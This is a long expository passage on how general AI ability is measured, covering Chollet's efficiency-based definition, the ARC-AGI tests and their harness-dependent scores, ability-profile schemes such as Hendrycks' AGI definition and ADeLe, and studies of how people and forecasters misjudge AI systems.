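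Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill on the same task. The first starts with prior knowledge of 0.80, gets 0.10 from practice and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.09, so its fraction is 0.09/(0.80 + 0.10), or 0.1. The second starts with 0.20, gets 0.20 from practice and faces a difficulty of 0.60, so its fraction is 0.60/(0.20 + 0.20), or 1.5. An ordinary test of skill would give them equal marks, but this measure gives the second system 15 times as much credit.

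The formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. The evaluator chooses the value of each task, and Chollet calls these values subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, an evaluator would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.

Some people dispute whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They were thinking of computing resources, though, and their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

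### Novelty as a property of the test

Chollet's most useful idea for judging surprising results is developer-aware generalisation, which means success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. Machine learning researchers usually ask only whether the examples are new to the system, so they can overlook how the developer's knowledge contributed to its success.

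In the 1960s, Evans developed a program called ANALOGY that could solve geometric puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. The puzzles may have been new to the program, but Evans knew the type and had worked out a general method for solving it. On Chollet's account, Evans had done the part that required intelligence.

The earlier definitions of surprise all depended on someone's reaction to a result. Developer-aware generalisation depends instead on how the test is designed. The examiner writes new tasks and keeps them secret, so that any success is unprepared, whether or not it surprises anyone. This resembles the argument for untrained competence, but here the examiner chooses the tasks in advance and counts the failures, which nobody did in the tractor example.

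Keeping puzzles secret protects the individual puzzles better than it protects their general type. A developer who has seen a few hundred examples can produce many similar ones and train on those.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, to put these ideas into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three attempts. The corpus had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which were private.

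An ARC answer is either right or wrong, like a proof, but the solver isn't told the puzzle's rules. The puzzles use no language and require only knowledge that Chollet considers roughly innate in people, such as ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most approaches to ARC-AGI-1 scored below 20% for years, until the winner of a 2024 competition that limited computing power reached 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles but combined rules in more complicated ways. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

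| Version | What the test-taker has to work out | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | The rule behind a few pairs of grids | Below 20% until 2024 | 55.5% (2024 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Several rules that interact | 24.03% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | The controls, rules and goal of a game | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% with standard software, 100% with a provider's own (December 2026) |

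*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level of its games by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI system needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system gets 1%. A system that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human player would score 25%, compared with 50% without the squaring. The very low scores in March therefore didn't mean that the models had failed to finish 99% of the levels.

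Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best verified score on the non-public games in July was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software around the model. With a harness suited to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

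Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. Four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that could run offline, and Yi-Chia Chen won with the 91.25% shown in the table.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score, because the foundation regards solving problems cheaply as part of intelligence. Competition entries to the earlier versions had a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. By contrast, the September run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the provider's. Making the model think harder saved money, because it needed fewer moves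 and so fewer calls to the model. At medium effort it scored 38.6% for about $48,000.

### What a high ARC score shows

The gap between harnesses makes it unclear whether the test measures the model alone or the model together with its harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the provider's version also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for these two settings using GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument is reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

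Scores from more elaborate harnesses are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games alone and 85.1% with the harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. Their method is general, but people designed it with these games in mind, which counts as prior knowledge on Chollet's theory. The public games were also no longer new to developers.

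The scoring also leaves out most of what evaluators should control for under the theory. It counts the actions a system takes inside a game but not the text and code the system learned from beforehand. In 2019 Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and today's language models have far more. A model could therefore get 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still score low on his formula. According to Faisal, a very small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That lower score may be the more impressive result by Chollet's standard.

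The choice of puzzles also creates a selection effect. *ARC Prize 2025* describes them as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation replaces each version as models master it. Narayanan's criticism of Moravec's paradox applies here, because tasks chosen for that contrast can't show how people and machines compare across all tasks. A low score on a new version mostly confirms that the designers found a weakness. A rapid rise in scores is more informative because it shows that the weakness wasn't a lasting limit, though the system may have other weaknesses.

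ARC's defenders can accept this. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and presents its series of tests as a measure of how far AI still falls short of that. A test can help show where AI falls short without covering all of human ability. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

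### Human abilities as a template

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. They avoid puzzles designed around the weaknesses of machines.

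Their scheme has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. A system with full marks everywhere scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
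| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics gets only a tenth of the marks, and GPT-5 already had all of them in 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026 would not have raised a system's score, because the standard is a well-educated adult. That ceiling is sensible for deciding whether a system has the usual range of human abilities, but the scale can't measure anything beyond it.

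*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, praises this one for its long record of test construction and its precise comparison group. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. A system could get full marks without ever starting a task on its own.

The choice of areas is also open to dispute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory areas, including touch, smell and bodily movement, from the list they worked from. An AI therefore gets no points for being able to load a washing machine. Chollet had already argued that tests of general AI shouldn't reward abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. If general knowledge and mathematics also count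 as such abilities, the group accounts for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

A deeper objection is to using human test categories for machines at all. Legg and Hutter pointed out that human intelligence tests assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person but not for a machine, which may be one reason language models' IQ scores were such a poor guide to their other abilities.

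The equal weights have attracted the most direct criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing long-term memories. Speed adds nine points to the system's total, although the system can't retain anything new between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that we should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to an ordinary average because strength in one area can hide a complete absence of ability in another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero.

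This criticism applies to scores below 100%. Whatever positive weights are chosen, a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every area. The weights do affect claims about progress, such as that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. Nothing in the scheme shows that the next ten points will take as much work as the last ten.

### Common scales of difficulty

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, a method that doesn't need a total score. It uses 18 rubrics to rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a task demands, from 0 for almost none to 5 and beyond. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). With 18 ratings per question, that makes 289,944 ratings.

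A question about an obscure tax rule might rate 4 for specialised knowledge and 1 for logical reasoning, while a seating puzzle might rate 0 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. Evaluators then measure how a system's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. The system's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Because tasks and systems are placed on the same scales, we can compare what a task requires with what a system can do.

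The ratings also help check construct validity. If most questions in a "reasoning" benchmark require little reasoning and a lot of knowledge, the ratings will show it. The levels don't depend on how well current systems perform, so a task doesn't drop to level 2 merely because every new model can do it.

The developers use the ratings, plus another for how hard the answer is to guess, to train a predictor that estimates whether a given system will succeed on a given question. They report high predictive power on new questions from familiar tasks and on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. The second result matters more here because someone deciding whether to rely on a system usually has a task that isn't in any benchmark.

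This also defines an unexpected success precisely. If evaluators rate the tractor question in advance and the predictor gives the system a 5% chance, a correct diagnosis is unexpected given a written record of what the system could do before. If the predictor gives it 90%, the company's surprise shows only that nobody had made the comparison. A single unlikely success could be luck, but a run of them on similar questions would suggest that the ability profile is wrong or that one of the 18 scales doesn't capture what the task requires.

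ADeLe also depends on debatable human choices, including the 18 scales and their rubrics. All the questions in the first version are text, so we can learn little from its profiles about how a robot would perform in a kitchen. Contamination could also inflate the estimates of a system's abilities. Good prediction on new tasks is evidence against such inflation, but only for tasks reasonably like the ones in the test.

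### Can any set of tasks stand for everything?

Raji and colleagues (2021) made a general criticism of such schemes in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold rather arbitrary collections, and the door to "everything else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think influential vision and language benchmarks have the same problem. Each is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, but researchers treat a high score as progress towards general ability.

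For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many had vague or disputed definitions of the quality they were meant to measure. The problems with definitions support the call to define general ability first. They don't show that a definition removes the designers' choices, and all four schemes above still contain some.

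A small example shows how much those choices can matter. Three imaginary systems have scores out of 100 in mathematics, long-term memory and vision.

| System | Mathematics | Memory | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average if mathematics counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 57.5 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 47.5 |

With equal weights, B is ahead of A. If mathematics counts for half and the other two areas share the rest equally, A is ahead of B. The ranking switches when the weight on mathematics reaches 40%. An evaluator who thinks mathematics is central to intelligence and one who thinks it is a narrow specialism will rank A and B differently even if they agree about every score.

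The example also contains a reply to the sceptics. B beats C in every area, so no choice of weights can put C ahead. The critics are right that a single ranking of A and B reflects its author's preferences, but it doesn't follow that all comparisons do. Evaluators can publish the separate scores, report the rankings that hold under any reasonable weights, and leave the others open. (Some researchers go further and deny that AI abilities fit on a single scale at all.)

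Defenders can add that everyone who uses a test has to choose weights. A hospital that wants help with patient records has good reason to give memory a high weight, and an employer might weight tasks by what people pay for them. An examiner who improvises tasks or collects mathematics problems has also chosen weights, usually without writing them down. Theorists at least state their weights openly, so others can object to them, as Reynolds did to the ten equal shares.

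We can also trust a set of tasks somewhat more if results on it predict results on other tasks. Chollet's requirements for a good benchmark include data on how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. When he introduced ARC, he had not yet collected enough data to study even human performance on it properly. ADeLe comes closer to meeting the requirement because it predicts results on unseen benchmarks, but those benchmarks are still tests rather than real-world tasks.

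## Whether human expectations are a sound yardstick

Most people judge an AI system by trying it on a few tasks and noticing what surprises them, not by applying a theory or a benchmark. A surprise may mean that the system is more capable than anyone had reason to think. But it may only mean that people had a poor idea of what is hard for such systems, in which case we learn about their expectations rather than the system's ability.

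### Human difficulty as a guide to machines

A teacher marking a mathematics test treats a correct answer as a better sign of ability when the question is hard, and a mistake as a worse sign when the question is easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge AI the same way, a habit they call human projection.

Researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the participants, but it got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

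They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a question was ten points higher, participants' estimates of the chance of success were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual results had no reliable link with how hard people found the questions. After seeing how ChatGPT did on one question, participants raised their estimates most if it had solved a hard one and cut them most if it had failed an easy one.

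An invented example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose an able student solves easy questions with probability 0.95 and hard ones with probability 0.60, while a weak student manages 0.80 and 0.10. A good machine solves 0.85 of both kinds and a poor machine 0.65 of both. These are the likelihood ratios in favour of the abler student or the better machine:

| Result | Student | Machine |
|---|---|---|
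| Solves an easy question | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Solves a hard question | 6 | 1.3 |
| Fails an easy question | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Fails a hard question | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Someone who interprets a machine's results as they would a student's will be far too impressed when it succeeds at a hard task and too dismissive when it fails at an easy one.

The habit can also lead to bad decisions. In a second experiment, people answered 78% of an easy set of questions correctly and 23% of a harder set, while the AI answered 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, then decided who should answer ten questions from each set. The best plan was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one, which would give an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a humanlike manner, 34%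 of participants used it for everything and 55% found the best plan. When they presented it as a black box, 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best plan. Each group had just under 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Most of its answers were very useful, and the experiment showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Other parents had rated these mistaken answers equally useless, but some were easier to understand as human misunderstandings. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is a more natural mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% further among people who saw the odder mistakes, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of the others.

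ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and the researchers don't claim that AI performance is always unrelated to how hard a task is for humans. They mainly found that people relied on human difficulty even where it didn't predict AI performance. This is a problem both for people who are impressed when a model completes a hard proof and for critics who dismiss a model because it can't count the letters in "strawberry".

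### Why a better model can disappoint more

After seeing a model answer one question, users also have to guess which others it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

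For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their expectations. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, does little to change anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. So the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They trained a small language model to predict the revisions, and it predicted revisions more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

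This kind of guessing can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

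The researchers looked for the same effect in eight real models. They used their small model to predict what people would expect, then compared those expectations with the models' answers on 500 pairs of questions. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. They also tried a setting for high-stakes work, where wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones. In that setting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. They think GPT-4 came last because its good answers made people overconfident about its other answers.

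The high-stakes scores are so close that their order could easily be partly due to chance. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but the experiment is weaker evidence that this happened with GPT-4. Some of the individual failures are convincing, though. Meta's largest Llama-2 model correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then got a short sum wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed another that was almost identically worded.

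### Expecting a single ability

Participants in that study saw only one answer before revising their estimates. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gave people much more information. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

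Two-thirds of the workers saw the real scores after every set. The others saw none, and on average they expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback corrected much of this, mostly within the first six sets. But even at the end, people rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions above equally good human partners.

People also expected an AI system's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's would, although the actual patterns were similar for both. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, and it persisted despite repeated feedback. For instance, after the first round, which showed them one set of scores from each topic, people with a less accurate AI partner lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including two where their estimates were already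 too low.

This bias matters for the tractor example because a person who assumes that a machine has one underlying ability will treat a surprise in one field as evidence about its ability in every other field. The assumption may be roughly right for some systems, depending on how their abilities are correlated, but the people in this experiment didn't get it from the evidence they had.

More recent evidence suggests that people still misjudge what AI will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict what they would have chosen themselves, and those with more experience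 of AI were no more accurate.

These problems have no correct answers, so the experiment measures a model's behaviour rather than its ability. GPT-4o has also been overtaken several times, and nobody in these four studies was judging a system like those of late 2026, so the exact figures should not be carried over. Still, there is little sign that using AI often is enough to correct people's expectations of it.

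### What forecasters expected

Even experts can underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including the MATH collection of competition problems.

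The medal's surprisal was about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. It was much lower for anyone who had followed the field until that summer, because AI systems had already solved Olympiad problems rated harder than any of the five. Much of the surprise came from comparing a 2025 result with forecasts made in 2022.

Recent forecasts over shorter periods have often been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 with what had happened by the end of the year.

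| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Before most respondents answered, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the first two starting scores to 24% and about 72%. Even so, these forecasters predicted the rise on FrontierMath almost exactly, and it would have surprised most of the public. They weren't typical, since the survey mostly reached followers of an AI newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They overestimated progress on software repairs and greatly underestimated revenue.

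Research mathematics has been harder to predict. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert estimate of a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. A year later, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million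 lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner the night before that announcement. Someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things any more.

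The panel's 10% makes its members look more wrong about AI than they were. Some gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Estimates also varied widely, and a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030. But others had argued that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI. Those experts either underestimated what the machines could do or overestimated what the problems required.

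The Forecasting Research Institute has since found, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that both groups raised their expectations of AI between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026. But forecasters sometimes overestimate technology. In the 2022 tournament, they were much too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended each existing trend.

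That last result suggests that comparing a system with the recent trend for similar systems is a better standard than surprise. The comparison at least doesn't depend on who was paying attention, but it measures how fast systems improve, not how broad their abilities are. A sudden improvement in mathematics may only mean that developers found a better way to train for it.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

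In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a conference where a panel of prominent researchers mostly agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

The panel went quiet, and eventually two people gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%.

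Yudkowsky asked people to name the least impressive thing that AI won't do in two years. Almost anyone can name something spectacular, but naming the least impressive thing forces people to say where they think the limit is. They have to commit to an answer in advance, and the short deadline means that everyone will soon find out whether they were right.

The challenge tests the forecaster, not the machine. Yudkowsky argued that people who know what AI will be unable to do in ten years should find it easier to say what it will be unable to do in two, so the panel's silence showed that its confidence had little basis. This is persuasive against anyone who claims detailed knowledge of the obstacles, but less so against someone with a vaguer reason to expect a long wait. A researcher might believe that general AI needs many more discoveries without knowing which small task will be solved next,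 just as we can be confident that January will be colder than July without knowing next Tuesday's temperature.

Today's language models resolve such pronouns easily, but the models in Artificial Analysis's robot test almost never managed to load a dishwasher. Neither task would have impressed the public in 2017, so ranking tasks by impressiveness would have helped little in predicting which one AI would manage first.

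### Chess and the moving goalposts

People who miss a forecast can also decide afterwards that the task didn't matter. This habit of discounting a task once a machine can do it is called the AI effect, and chess is the standard example. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had long served as a stand-in for thinking but suddenly became less important to discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" in this way to keep humans on the special side of it. According to the same article, hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025.

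Money can depend on what counts as artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on when OpenAI reaches it, and under the companies' October 2025 agreement, a panel of experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has done so.

The usual defence is that people learned from Deep Blue what winning at chess requires. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad powers of planning and judgement to beat the world champion. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, with methods that were little use for anything else. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were correcting a mistake.

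Yudkowsky adds that we should expect this mistake to be common, because nobody knows in advance which impressive tasks have an easy shortcut, and machines will tend to do those tasks first. Suppose a fifth of the tasks that people consider signs of intelligence have a shortcut, and in a given year machines master half of those and 2% of the rest. Then 86% of the tasks they master that year will have had a shortcut. The first surprises are therefore a poor sample of the tasks people consider signs of intelligence, and they deserve some discounting as evidence of general ability. Yudkowsky discounted AlphaGo's victories at Go less than Deep Blue's at chess, because AlphaGo relied on more general methods.

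But even the most stubborn critic can use this defence. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) borrows a way to separate good uses from bad ones from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Another astronomer looked there and found Neptune. Followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new. Like the astronomers who predicted Neptune, a critic who discounts one test should explain what it missed and offer a new test that a machine could pass. The essay counts the ARC-AGI series as a good use because each version states in advance what it is meant to measure.

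The essay also explains how people can sincerely discover a requirement late. One student had made friends online, entirely through text. The student realised only when comparing these friends with AI companions that each friend expected to meet up if they were ever in the same town. That expectation had always been part of the friendship, but nobody had needed to say so.

Probability theory adds a stricter condition. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that a system has general ability at 0.20 and thinks it equally likely to pass or fail some task. If a failure would lower that estimate to 0.10, a pass must raise it to 0.30, because the two possible estimates must average 0.20. The sceptic may lower the estimate again on learning that the system used a narrow trick. But a sceptic who would have counted the failure and dismisses the pass without asking how the system did it has changed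 the standard after seeing the result. The same rule applies to enthusiasts who celebrate every success and explain away every failure.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think both sides of this debate share a mistaken assumption. They call it the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If that were right, one absurd mistake could show that a machine was far below us, and one brilliant success that it was near or above us.

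They replace the linear model with a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. But they see no neutral way to list or weight those goals and environments, so they hold that any single figure for general intelligence would be arbitrary. Humans are the usual standard only because we set it, and a dolphin could equally judge us poorly for being unable to communicate by echolocation.

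Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" because it resembles our own, and AI "strange". Strangeness in this sense depends on the observer as well as the machine. Because machines differ from us in structure and history, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have a jagged profile, with superhuman ability in some areas, poor performance in others, and odd errors even where it is strong.

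An adversarial image is a picture that researchers have altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that an image-recognition program labels wrongly. A study by Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics have taken the mislabeling as proof that the programs understand nothing, but humans also fall for optical illusions, and people don't usually conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence.

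Sceptics therefore can't use a bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, to rule out general intelligence, and enthusiasts can't use success on an IQ test to establish it. This fits well with the experiments on ordinary users. How strange people find a machine's results depends partly on how much they expected it to resemble a person.

The theory could be proved wrong, though it may look too accommodating because it allows for both odd successes and odd failures. It claims that a machine's abilities in different areas are only loosely connected. If success in one area turned out to predict success in most others, the linear model would be a fair approximation. The dolphin comparison also has limited force for practical purposes, since an employer who wants the dishes washed can reasonably care about dishes, even if that is a narrow standard of intelligence.

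### Many surprises in many fields

One surprise can't settle whether a system is general, but a long list of successes in different fields is direct evidence of generality as Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it. They define a general intelligence as one that succeeds across a broad range of tasks, and their warning is only about "a single task or small range of tasks".

Suppose a narrow system does well in one of twenty separate fields, and a broad but jagged system does well in twelve. If we hear only about each system's best result, we can't tell them apart, because each has one impressive success. If an examiner instead tests both in five fields picked at random, the broad system will fail in at least one about 95% of the time, so a single failure is no reason to call it narrow. But it will succeed in two or more about 94% of the time, which the narrow system can never do.

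This works only if the examiner chooses separate fields before seeing the results and counts the failures. Ten surprises in algebra, geometry and programming may all come from the same training, and should count for much less than ten from unrelated areas. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that dividing the world into twenty fields is arbitrary. But some comparisons come out the same on every reasonable list of fields, just as some do under every reasonable weighting of a test.

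A company could train a system separately for each of the twenty fields. The system would be broad by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, which counts stored skill as well as flexible learning. Chollet would give it much less credit, because he cares about how efficiently a system learns something new. The examiner would have to test the system on a field the company hadn't trained it for to find out whether it could cope with a twenty-first.

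The GPT-6 models of 2026 have proved research-level theorems, designed the shapes of proteins that bound their targets, and played a tune with a simulated robot's fingers. Together, these successes are much harder to reconcile with a narrow system than any one of them would be alone. But people compiled this list after the successes, and outsiders know little about which of these tasks OpenAI had trained the models to do.

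## Whether success on formal tasks carries over to other work

OpenAI's GPT-6 models can prove theorems and play a tune with a robot's fingers. A good proof is a sign of wider ability if practice at proofs also made the models better at other kinds of task, which is called transfer. But if OpenAI trained them separately for each task, learning to prove theorems didn't help them play the tune, and another company's theorem prover might be bad at music.

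### The sceptics' case

When a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we assume they can also recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar problem and have some idea what would change if it lost one of its properties. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this is a "broken inference" when the speaker is a language model. Developers optimise these models for quick tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples. Some of the best signs of understanding take a long time to appear and are hard to score, so a model can do well on everything its developers measure without showing them.

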